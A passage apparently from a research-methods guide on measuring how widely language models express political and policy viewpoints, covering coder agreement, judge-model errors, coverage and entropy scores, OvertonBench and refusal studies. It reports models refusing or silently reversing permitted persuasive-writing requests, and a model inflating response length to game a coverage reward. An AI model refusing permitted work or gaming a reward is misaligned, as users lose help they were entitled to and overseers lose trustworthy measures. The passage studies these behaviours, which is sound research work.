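The squared differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ (6 × 35), or about .09. The model gives the most space to tax revenue, which residents rank fifth, and the least to owners' income, which residents rank third.

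A low correlation shows that the model and the residents order the considerations differently. It doesn't show that the model omits anything, since its replies here include all six, or that the model's order is worse. Residents may seldom think about fire exits, and a reply that mentions them could help readers. The wording of the survey question can also affect the residents' order, because "What bothers you most about tourist lets?" invites complaints about noise, which may not be what people think the city should weigh most.

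Chance is another explanation. With six items, a correlation must reach about .89 before a conventional test rules out an accidental match, so a moderate correlation is weak evidence for or against a real one. With 15 items, the threshold is about .5. The survey's own ranking may also be unstable, which a researcher can check by splitting the respondents into two random halves and correlating the halves' rankings. If these correlate at only .6, no model's ranking can be expected to match the survey's much more closely.

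If most residents are tenants, a model's ranking of concerns may correlate highly with the residents' overall ranking and still put owners' concerns last. The researcher should therefore also compare the model's ranking with each group's.

Comparing the model with both a survey and the news can help explain its emphasis. For national issues, the Comparative Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* provides a single list of topics for both *New York Times* coverage and survey answers about the country's most important problem. If a model's ranking of topics followed the newspaper much more closely than the public, its training text would be a plausible cause, though the correlation couldn't prove it. All the rankings need to use the same edition of the codebook. In one revision, the project moved immigration out of labour and into a topic of its own, which could change the rank of both.

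### Measuring agreement between coders

Two people should code a sample of replies independently, without knowing which model wrote them. The simplest check is the percentage of replies on which they agree, but this can be high even if they never agree about what the study is looking for. Artstein gives the example of a text in which about 1 percent of the words belong to a category. If two coders each mark a completely different 1 percent, they still agree on 98 percent of the words.

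*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed between the coders and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agree no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read ten replies and record whether each one mentions the ban. They both answer "no" for seven replies and "yes" for two, and they split on one. Their raw agreement is 90 percent. Alpha takes three steps:

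1. The coders disagree on one reply in ten, so *D*ₒ is 0.10.
2. Together they gave 20 answers, 15 "no" and 5 "yes". If someone draws two of these answers at random, the chance that they differ is (2 × 15 × 5) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.395. This is *D*ₑ.
3. Alpha is 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.395, or about .75.

Now suppose that both coders answer "no" for nine replies and split on the tenth. Raw agreement is still 90 percent. But there are now 19 "no" answers and one "yes", so *D*ₑ is (2 × 19 × 1) ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.10, and alpha is 0. The coders never agreed that a reply mentions the ban, so these data are no evidence that they can recognize one that does.

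Content analysts often ask for an alpha of at least .80 and accept about .67 for tentative conclusions. Ten replies are far too few to tell whether a study meets either standard. If the coders in the first example had split on one more of the replies they both marked "no", alpha would have fallen from .75 to about .55. The sample needs enough replies that mention each position. The study should also report alpha separately for each position, because high agreement on easy cases such as the tax may hide poor agreement on a harder one. Software such as the R package *krippendorffsalpha* calculates alpha for any number of coders.

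Training improves agreement among coders. Card and colleagues gave their coders little feedback at first, but later held weekly meetings about the frames that coders most often confused. Pairs who disagreed on a primary frame also met to discuss it. Agreement on the same immigration articles was significantly higher after these changes, although only one coder worked on both rounds, so the coders differed as well as the training.

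Some disagreement between coders will remain, and not all of it is error. Two of Card and colleagues' coders agreed on which passages of a *Denver Post* editorial about immigration were economic, but one coded the opening as policy and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues treat such differences as evidence that audiences read a text in different ways.

Coders also differ in how many frames they see. The average per article ranged from 2.0 for one coder to 3.7 for another. If one person coded all of Claude's replies and another all of Gemini's, a difference this large between the coders could be mistaken for a difference in range between the models. Each coder should therefore receive an equal share of every model's replies.

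### Where judge models fall short

Few studies can have people read tens of thousands of replies, so a judge model usually codes most of them. Kunjar and colleagues found that the results can be uneven. Two of the researchers coded 100 articles about mpox for seven frames, discussed their disagreements and coded the articles again. The models were scored against one researcher's final labels, and Claude Sonnet 4 did best. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure much like alpha.

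| Frame | Two people, before discussion | Two people, after discussion | Claude and the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial disparities and the name "monkeypox" | .74 | .90 | .95 |
| Human-interest stories | .64 | .94 | .88 |
| Public health failure | .64 | .86 | .68 |
| Global relations | .39 | .71 | .51 |
| Broader health issues | .46 | .84 | .51 |
| Sexual stigma and transmission | .66 | .87 | .47 |
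| Epidemic preparedness | .48 | .74 | .42 |
| Average | .57 | .84 | .63 |

Claude averaged .63, with a range from .42 to .95. Reporting only the average would overstate how well the model identified arguments about epidemic preparedness.

On five of the seven frames, Claude agreed with the answer key more than the two people agreed with each other before their discussion. The people did better afterwards, but that comparison favors them because one had written the key and the other had just discussed the articles with that person. Some frames appeared in only about ten articles, so their figures are rough. Newer models may do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025.

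The two open models in the study, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, too often marked a frame as present when it was not. This error matters especially in a study of narrowing because it makes the range of frames in a model's answers look wider than it is. Step-by-step reasoning, human feedback and review of the labels by another model did little to improve overall performance.

Models used as coders may do worse outside English. *Read Between the Lines* (2025), a study of bias in Bangla news, warns that they may favour certain viewpoints, and that the problem is greater in languages with few digital resources.

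### Testing a judge

The researcher needs a test set of replies, coded by people, that includes replies from every model under study. The researcher should not use this set to adjust the judge's instructions. Kunjar and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 articles for a test set, but a position that appears in 5 percent of replies would appear in only about five of 100 chosen at random. The researcher can add replies that the judge has marked as containing the position, as long as the calculations allow for them.

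Human coders should finish coding before they see the judge's answers. Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, had ten people choose frames for ten news texts and then read a model's explanation of its own choice. They rated the explanations 4.1 out of 5 on average and often found them sensible even when the model had chosen a different frame. Such explanations can help coders notice a frame they missed. But if coders see them first, their labels may drift towards the judge's, and the test will overstate the judge's accuracy.

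For each position, the *hit rate* is how often the judge marks the position when a reply contains it, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often the judge marks it when a reply doesn't. Researchers should calculate both rates separately for each model, because a judge may code plain replies accurately but mark positions that vague replies don't contain.

A second judge from another company can help find doubtful cases. If the two judges disagree about whether a reply mentions the ban, a person should read it. The researcher can also report the main results under each judge, which would reveal the kind of dependence on the judge that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes, so people should also check a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

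### Correcting for the judge's errors

Once the error rates are known, the researcher can correct the judge's counts. The share of replies that the judge marks as mentioning the ban consists of hits and false alarms, which gives the formula

true share = (judge's share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose one model writes plainly and another vaguely, and the judge finds the ban in 30 percent of each model's replies. The judge's hit rate is 90 percent for both, but its false-alarm rate is 5 percent for the plain model and 20 percent for the vague one.

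| Model | Judge's share | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 90% | 5% | 29% |
| Vague | 30% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

The uncorrected figures would suggest that the two models mention the ban equally often, when the plain model does so about twice as often.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimated error rates. If the vague model's false-alarm rate is estimated from 50 human-coded replies without the ban, it could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percent, and the corrected share from 0 to 24 percent. With 400 such replies, the corrected share would lie between about 9 and 18 percent, before allowing for uncertainty in the hit rate. Replies without the ban are common in this example, so coding more of them is an easy way to make the estimate more precise.

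## Scoring how much of the range is expressed

Once coders have listed the positions in each reply, a researcher can turn the lists into scores. The researcher needs more than one score because a model may name every position yet recommend the same one in nearly all its replies, or pad its replies with positions that nobody holds. The examples below use five positions on tourist lets: a tax, a cap on nights, a ban in the old town, no new rules and a citywide ban.

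### Coverage and validity

A model can raise its coverage simply by writing more. If it proposed fifty policies, it would probably hit all five positions on the list, and the other 45 would cost it nothing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with *validity*, the share of the expressed positions that people in fact hold:

coverage = positions in both the reply and the reference range ÷ positions in the reference range

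validity = positions in both the reply and the reference range ÷ positions in the reply

Suppose a reply suggests a tax, a cap, an old-town ban and a permit lottery, and no resident has proposed the lottery. The reply's coverage is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, and its validity is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

A model can do as well as people without either score reaching 1. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared five small open models with people on three creative tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a text as within the human range if its meaning was close enough to that of at least one human text in a reference sample. On average, between 94 and 98 percent of the models' texts met this test, but only 35 to 47 percent of the human texts had a model text similarly close in meaning.

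Yang and colleagues then scored a second group of people in the same way. This group's texts covered about 89 percent of the reference texts, so 0.89 is a fairer maximum for the models than 1. Between 90 and 93 percent of the group's texts fell within the human range, a lower share than for the models. A validity slightly below 1 may therefore mean only that the reference sample missed some views that people hold.

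The second sample has to be the same size as the model's, because a larger sample covers more of the range. For tourist lets, a researcher could build the list from half of the survey respondents and score the other half against it. The range of policies people support is much smaller than the range of plots they invent, so the human score would probably be closer to 1 than it is for fan fiction.

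Yang and colleagues also show how much a coverage score depends on what counts as a match. On a task that asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, the models' coverage was 21 percent of the human figure under a strict definition of a match and 60 percent under a loose one. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage on that task from 0.21 to 0.50 and reduced the share of texts within the human range from 0.97 to 0.92.

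Coverage counts a position held by one resident in a hundred the same as one held by half the city. *Prevalence-weighted coverage* adds up the shares of people who hold the positions a reply expresses. Suppose 30 percent of residents want a tax, 20 percent want a cap, 20 percent want an old-town ban, 20 percent want no new rules, and 10 percent want a citywide ban. A reply that names only the tax and the cap has a coverage of 0.40 and a weighted coverage of 0.50.

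The weighted score measures the share of people who would find their own view in the reply. It is poor at detecting when minority views are missing. A model that never mentions the citywide ban can still score 0.90, so a study of narrowing also needs the unweighted score.

### How evenly a model spreads its replies

Suppose a model recommends one policy per reply. In 100 replies, it recommends the tax 70 times, and the cap, the old-town ban and no new rules 10 times each. It never recommends the citywide ban. Its coverage across the replies is four out of five, but this score doesn't reflect how often users get the same answer.

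*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly the replies are spread. If *p* is the share of replies that recommend a position, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the sum runs over all the positions and a share of zero adds nothing. The tax contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or 0.25, and each of the three policies with a share of 0.1 contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.23. The total is 0.94.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, but raising *e* to the power of *H* gives the *effective number of positions*, which is the number of equally common positions that would have the same entropy. Here it is *e*^0.94, or about 2.6 out of 5. A model that always recommended the tax would score 1, and one that recommended all five positions equally often would score 5.

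Entropy takes no account of which positions are common or what people think. If the model swapped its shares for the tax and the citywide ban, the effective number would still be 2.6. To compare a model with a population, researchers often use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p* ÷ *m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q* ÷ *m*)

Here *p* is the model's share for a position, *q* is the population's share, and *m* is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model and the population have no position in common. The table compares three invented models with the residents described above.

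| Invented model | Tax | Cap | Old-town ban | No new rules | Citywide ban | Coverage | Effective number | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recommends the tax | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| Close to the residents | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| Recommends all equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The model that is close to the residents has a low divergence even though it never recommends what one resident in ten wants. Wu and Bodhwani warn of this with a similar example, and advise checking for missing answers as well as measuring overall divergence. They also ask researchers to say whether they report the divergence or its square root, which some software calculates instead.

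The divergence also ignores the order of positions. If every resident wanted a cap of 30 nights, a model that recommended 40 nights would score as badly as one that recommended no limit. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compares nine models with Americans' answers to 1,498 survey questions, many of them on scales such as "a great deal" to "not at all". To account for the order of the answers, it uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the public's. This measure suits ordered answers, but not positions such as a tax and a ban, which have no natural distance between them.

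### Topics and whole perspectives

A high coverage score also depends on what the researcher counts. In a study of book reviews published in June 2026, Majer and colleagues measured coverage at two levels. They sorted the sentences in human reviews of a book into topics, then described each review by its mix of topics. They grouped similar mixes into five clusters per book and treated these clusters as perspectives. If the subject were tourist lets, the topics would include rents, noise and owners' income. A perspective would be a typical combination of topics, such as a tenant worrying about rents and noise without mentioning owners.

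| Model and prompt | Topics covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain | 41.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, personas | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5, plain | 71.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, personas | 97.9% | 33.8% |

When the persona prompts asked Gemini to write each review as a different person described in the prompt, it mentioned nearly every topic that people discussed, but its reviews fell into fewer than two of the five perspective clusters on average. Held-out human reviews covered 97.6 percent of the perspectives. Gemini covered far more topics than GPT-4.1 mini but fewer perspectives.

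Entropy shows part of the reason. Majer and colleagues report it in bits, and raising 2 to the power of each figure gives the effective number of topics. This is about 32 for human reviewers, 22 for Gemini with personas and 9 for GPT-4.1 mini with a plain prompt. Gemini covered rare topics, but much less often than people did.

Majer and colleagues' divergence figures for topics and perspectives can't be compared directly, for the reason Wu and Bodhwani give. The表 topic figures are the measure itself, while the perspective figures are its square. Gemini's 0.12 for topics therefore looks worse than its 0.075 for perspectives, but squaring the topic figure gives 0.014, which is better.

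The results concern books, and the researchers' division into five clusters is coarse. Two reviewers can also discuss the plot and the characters in equal measure and disagree about both, so a mix of topics is not the same as an opinion. But the gap between the two levels is large, and a similar gap could easily arise with policy questions. If every reply about tourist lets weighs rents, noise, jobs and tax revenue in the same way, a coder will tick every consideration even though users keep getting the same overall view.

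### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave it to people to say whether a reply covers their view. Their benchmark takes its name from the Overton window, the range of answers that a society treats as reasonable. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and put 60 questions from two existing collections to eight models. Fifteen questions were political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 mostly concerned everyday values, such as "Is piracy theft?" The procedure ran as follows:

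1. Each participant received three of the questions and wrote a short statement of their own view on each.
2. They read the eight models' responses and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. They voted on at least ten statements by other participants, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
4. Software grouped people who had voted alike, and each group stood for one viewpoint.
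5. A response covered a viewpoint if the group's mean rating was at least 4.

A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. The voting is a strength because it avoids using a judge model to determine whether two opinions are the same. People approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups, so the groups' views differ but overlap.

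Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. A response that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.169. When groups were weighted by size, however, the models averaged 0.48, and only DeepSeek V3 beat the 0.524 that a response would have scored by satisfying only the largest group.

Pooling the eight responses, so that a viewpoint counts as covered if any of them covers it, raises the score to 0.687, which is still short of full coverage. Some of that rise may be luck, because a group gets eight chances to give a rating of 4, and small groups' averages vary a lot.

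Some groups are very small. About 60 people rated each question, and the software could place one person alone in a group. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four viewpoints and scored 0.25, but its weighted score was 0.017, or one person in sixty.

The question on gun control shows how much the two scores can differ. It asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights, and the votes produced six viewpoints. About 61 percent of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5 percent held a mixed position that accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. A response that covered only these two viewpoints would get an unweighted score of 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, and a weighted score of 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models scored zero.

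The ratings measure whether people feel represented, so they don't show that those seven responses mentioned no position on guns. Someone who wants no new gun laws may rate a fair summary of the debate at 3 because most of it describes other people's views, while people who agree with a one-sided response could rate it 5. The study included no response written to satisfy every group, so nobody knows how close to 1 a single response could get. Coding the same responses for the positions they mention would distinguish views the models left out from views they included in a way that disappointed the people who hold them.

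Models' rankings also depend on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest (0.358) and DeepSeek V3 lowest (0.219), while on the other 45, DeepSeek V3 scored highest and o4-mini second lowest. o4-mini had also scored highest in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' pilot, which used 30 political questions and 100 people. A study of contested public questions should therefore use the political scores, though they rest on only 15 questions.

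### How well a judge model reproduces the ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the political questions. They gave it a participant's written view and that participant's ratings of seven responses, and it predicted the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the participant's other seven ratings as the prediction was off by 0.70, so Gemini was only slightly more accurate.

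The headline rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones is much better, at 0.88, but the researchers obtained it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time and keeping them for the other seven. That suits a developer who wants to add one new model to an existing ranking, but it is weaker evidence of how well the judge ranks models alone. Ranking all eight models by the judge's published scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the human raters put seventh and the judge put first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68.

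Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used the judge to score three newer models without human ratings. Grok 4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. Since the judge overrated Claude by 0.10, we can't rank Grok above GPT on such a small gap, and even Gemini's low score needs to be checked against human ratings.

### Coverage and perceived slant

The political questions came from Model Slant, an earlier study in which people compared pairs of responses and said which was more politically slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with perceived neutrality and found a correlation of −0.41, so models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints.

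They suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic or centrist answer that leaves out minority views. This is plausible, and the pattern is what one would expect if empty hedges reduced coverage, but there is another explanation. On gun control, o4-mini satisfied the people who wanted stricter laws and those with a mixed view, but none of the other four groups. If it did so by leaning towards regulation, taking a side would have raised both its perceived slant and its score.

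The correlation is based on seven models and 15 questions. With so few models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.89 to 0.50. The data show that neutrality and coverage are separate things to measure, but not that increasing one reduces the other.

### What to do with refusals

Refusals can determine which of two models appears to express the wider range of viewpoints. Suppose model A refuses 20 percent of prompts, gives an empty hedge to another 20 percent, and covers three of the five positions in its answers to the remaining 60 percent. Model B answers every prompt and covers two of the five positions each time.

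| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and empty hedges count as zero | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Refusals are dropped, and empty hedges count as zero | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Refusals and empty hedges are both dropped | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If refusals count as zero, A scores 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and B scores higher. If the researcher drops the refusals, A's 0.36 is divided by the 80 percent of prompts that remain, which gives 0.45, and A scores higher. Scoring everything measures what a person asking a question can expect to see, while dropping both kinds of non-answer measures how broad the model's answers are when it does answer.

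In an early example of leaving refusals out, Santurkar and colleagues removed the "refused" option that many of their survey questions included, because it does not fit on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They rescaled the model's probabilities for the other answers to add up to 1 and compared refusal rates separately. If a model gave a probability of 0.5 to refusing, 0.4 to "a great deal" and 0.1 to "not at all", the rescaled probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2.

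Dropping refusals and rescaling the remaining answers was reasonable for a study of whose opinions a model reflects when it gives one. In a study of narrowing, the rescaled figures alone would make a model that refuses half the time look the same as one that never refuses. Dropping refusals also makes a model look broader if it declines the questions on which its answers would be narrowest.

When the last option was a hedge such as "neither" or "about the same", Santurkar and colleagues placed it at the mean of the other answers. That makes sense for a survey respondent who chooses a middle option, but a model that calls housing a complex issue in a free-text reply hasn't taken a middle position. Scoring the reply as one would credit the model with a view it never expressed.

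It can also help to calculate how much of a low score comes from each kind of behaviour. Model A's score of 0.36 is 0.64 short of full coverage. If it had answered every prompt the way it answered the 60 percent it did answer, its coverage would have been 0.60. Each kind of non-answer affects a fifth of the prompts, so it lowers the score by 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. The other 0.40 of the shortfall would remain even if the model always answered.

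| Source of the shortfall | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Empty hedges | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Omissions in answers | 1 − 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1 − 0.36 | 0.64 |

This suggests that a developer would gain more by making the answers broader than by eliminating refusals. But the split is only an illustration and doesn't measure causes. It assumes that the model would have answered the refused and hedged prompts like the others, which is doubtful because models probably refuse the questions they handle worst. If the answers to those prompts had covered only one position in five, refusals and hedges would each account for 0.04 of the shortfall, and omissions for 0.56.

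A researcher can test the assumption by rewording the refused prompts until the model answers some of them, then coding those answers. When comparing two models, a researcher can also report their coverage on the prompts both answered, so that neither benefits from avoiding hard questions.

### Listing views without substance

The reply "Options include a tax, a cap, an old-town ban, no new rules and a citywide ban" has perfect coverage but gives no reason for any option. A reader who had never heard of the citywide ban would not learn why anyone wants it. Such replies become a real risk once developers train models to raise a coverage score.

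*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a test that uses a language model to decide whether a response reflects a value such as free speech. The test counts the value as covered if even one sentence in the response implies the explanation of why that value matters, so a response can get credit for a value it addresses only in passing. Poole-Dayan first tried a similar method for OvertonBench but dropped it because it failed on long texts and on sentences that made several claims.

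In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained models directly on coverage. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Their models listed perspectives on a situation and then summarized them. The main reward was the share of reference perspectives that the list matched, and each listed perspective could match only one reference. Another language model wrote most of the references, and people reviewed them.

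Fu and colleagues added a smaller reward for lists without repetition. Response length settled during training with this reward but kept growing without it, which they describe as an attempt to inflate coverage through length. The extra text didn't improve results on their main test, where the version without the reward scored 53.9 and the version with it scored 54.6 on situations with five reference perspectives.

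That stopped the repetition, but the responses were still thin. One of their sample responses, about playing video games when there is no work to do, lists ten perspectives, and the summary gives each about one sentence. Seven favour playing, on grounds such as happiness, autonomy and the right to leisure, and three favour doing something useful. A coder who separated positions from reasons, as described earlier, would find two positions and several closely related reasons, with little argument for any of them.

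Fu and colleagues also ran their models on OvertonBench, but they asked the judge whether the response contained at least one clear perspective that matched a person's view, instead of whether the person would feel that the whole response represented their view. A trained 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.428. The same model without the training scored 0.337 when prompted for several perspectives, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. These scores can't be compared with the 0.35 to 0.41 that human raters gave, and Fu and colleagues call their version an adjusted setting rather than a replacement.

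They have a good argument for the change, since their models aim to describe a range of views and the original prompt tends to favour responses that take one side. The new question is also closer than the old one to coverage in the sense used here. The objection is that inclusion is easier to fake than representation. They partly guard against this by reserving the two highest marks for perspectives that are clear and prominent, but a judge model has to decide what counts as prominent.

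Researchers can ask people who hold a position both whether a reply includes their view and whether it represents that view well. If most supporters of a citywide ban answer yes to the first question and no to the second, the reply mentions the ban but represents it poorly. Coders can make a similar check by giving each reply two coverage scores, one for the positions it names and another for the positions it supports with at least one specific reason. The one-sentence list of options above would score 5 out of 5 on the first and 0 out of 5 on the second.

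## Measuring which positions a model will argue for on request

Coverage scores mostly describe how a model answers open questions. They don't measure how the same model responds when a tenants' group asks for a speech in favour of banning tourist lets. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, as two invented models show.

| Position | Model A mentions it unasked | Model A argues for it on request | Model B mentions it unasked | Model B argues for it on request |
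|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 96% | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| Cap | 92% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| No new rules | 8% | 95% | 90% | 93% |
| Ban | 3% | 94% | 88% | 12% |

Model A will argue for any position, which helps people who already hold a view but not those still learning what the options are. Model B tells most people that a ban is possible but seldom writes a speech for one. Tenants who want a ban therefore usually have to write their own letters to the council, while owners can use the model to draft theirs.

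A researcher can measure the range on request as follows:

1. For each position in the reference range, write the same tasks (a speech, a letter to a newspaper, a social media post) and change only the position.
2. Collect several replies to each prompt.
3. Give a reply 2 points if it argues for the requested position with at least one specific reason. Give it 1 point if it supports the position only weakly, and 0 if it refuses, evades or argues for something else.
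4. Count a position as part of the range on request if at least half of its replies earn 2 points.
5. Publish the average score for each position too, because the cut-off of one half is arbitrary.

The existing studies each do part of this.

### How far a model will go in each direction

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, applied the idea of an Overton window to what a model is willing to write. They had 27 models write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, both with no assigned role and as eight extreme characters, such as an "Economic Left-Wing Authoritarian". GPT-3.5 Turbo rated how far each essay agreed with its proposition. The ratings gave each character a point on the test's two scales, economic left to right and social libertarian to authoritarian. The window is the share of the whole space that these points mark out.

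The windows ranged from 0.3 percent of the space for Claude 2.1 to 67.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With no assigned role, Gemini's essays were well to the left and libertarian, scoring −5.1 on both scales from −10 to 10. That default score does not show how far the model would go when asked. Most models would not or could not write as authoritarians of the left or right, or as right-wing libertarians.

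Later models often had wider windows, though Alibaba's went the other way:

| Company | Earlier model | Window | Later model | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 0.3% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.4% |
| Meta | Llama 2 | 1.7% | Llama 4 | 50.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23.6% | GPT-5 mini | 62.5% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 29.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.5% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 32B | 51.8% | Qwen3 | 21.4% |

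The judge model was already old in 2025. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi checked it by rating 248 essays themselves, and found 90.3 percent agreement and a kappa of .81. That is good, but they call the agreement binary, which suggests it covers only which side an essay took. The size of a window also depends on how strongly each essay agrees or disagrees, which the check may barely test.

Neutral and refused essays are a more serious problem. The judge could rate an essay as neutral, and the method had some way of handling refusals, but the paper doesn't explain how either affected a model's position. The Political Compass Test has no neutral answer. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same default position, 0.4 on the economic scale and 2.4 on the social one. Two models that took sides on 62 propositions would probably not get the same scores. Unless this is a copying error, the most likely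 explanation is that both models mostly wrote neutral essays or refused, and that the scoring assigns a fixed position to a model that takes no sides.

If so, the map shows some refusals as opinions. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi describe DeepSeek-R1 and a related model, DeepScaler, as willing to express only economically centrist and somewhat authoritarian views, but a model that refused to write most of the essays might look much the same on the map.

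Refusals could also shrink a window more than proportionally. If a model refuses half the essays for every character, and each refusal counts as taking no side, every point moves halfway towards the centre and the area falls to a quarter of its size. A window of 60 percent would shrink to 15 percent. Mild essays would have a similar effect, so a small window can mean that a model refused, stayed neutral or argued only mildly.

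Each point on the map also averages results across 62 propositions from a single questionnaire. A model that played an authoritarian convincingly except on the death penalty would have nearly as large a window as one with no exceptions. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi acknowledge that the windows don't show which propositions a model declined to argue, or how well it argued. For a study of narrowing, the models' essays would be more useful than the map. A table comparing the side each essay took on a proposition with the side its character should have taken would show which positions were missing.

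### What refusal rates show

Asking a model directly to argue for a position avoids having to guess what a character would think about it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) did this with six chatbots in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, written for the think tank The Future of Free Speech. They asked for the main arguments behind controversial statements, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments, and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing them. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts. They were generally willing to write for one side but not the other, although Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call their evidence anecdotal.

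The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, returned to the question in *That Violates My Policies*, a longer report on AI and free expression. For one chapter, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave eight models 64 prompts each, on subjects such as reparations for slavery, Taiwan's independence and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments. The table shows refusal rates calculated from their acceptance rates.

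| Model in 2025 | Arguments refused (of 24) | Facebook posts refused (of 40) | All refused, 2025 | Company's model, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 60% | 47% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% | 54% |
| Llama 4 | 0% | 7% | 5% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% | not tested |
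| Grok 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Refusal rates fell for all three companies tested in both years, but the 2025 exercise used more prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable. The falls for Anthropic and Google are probably too large for the new prompts alone to explain. OpenAI's fall of nine percentage points is less certain because it amounts to about six prompts out of 64.

Refusals depended heavily on the genre of the request. Claude Sonnet 4 supplied every set of arguments but refused to write two in five of the posts, so a study that used only one of these tasks would have reported either no restriction or a severe one. Only the two Chinese models refused requests for arguments, and all of those refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre.

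These rates can't show whether refusals favour one side. A model that refuses 20 percent of paired requests might refuse both sides of one topic in five, or one side of two topics in five. The second pattern is closer to narrowing the range of viewpoints, but detecting it requires refusal counts for each position. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also chose the topics by consensus within their team and sent each prompt only once.

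In another chapter of the report, *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, Greene and Shapiro (2025) had models turn news headlines into opinion questions, then asked for a "yes" answer, a "no" answer and a social media post based on each. They found no outright refusals. But when they asked GPT and DeepSeek for posts answering "no", 22 percent of each model's posts answered "yes". When they asked for "yes", 11 percent of GPT's posts and 13 percent of DeepSeek's answered "no".

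This report calls these posts evasions, and a count of refusals would have missed all of them. The reversals also varied by topic. GPT was reluctant to write posts against free speech principles, and DeepSeek was reluctant to write posts claiming that China destabilizes the Middle East. GPT-4o judged which side each post took, so some apparent reversals may be classification errors.

### Comparing the two sides

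A model can accept both requests in a pair and still write a rousing speech for one side and a limp one for the other. Anthropic tests for this with 1,350 paired prompts, made by combining 150 topics in American politics with nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. According to the documentation, Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies on three measures:

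- *Even-handedness*: the grader compares the two replies in a pair and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. The measure is the share of pairs it considers similar.
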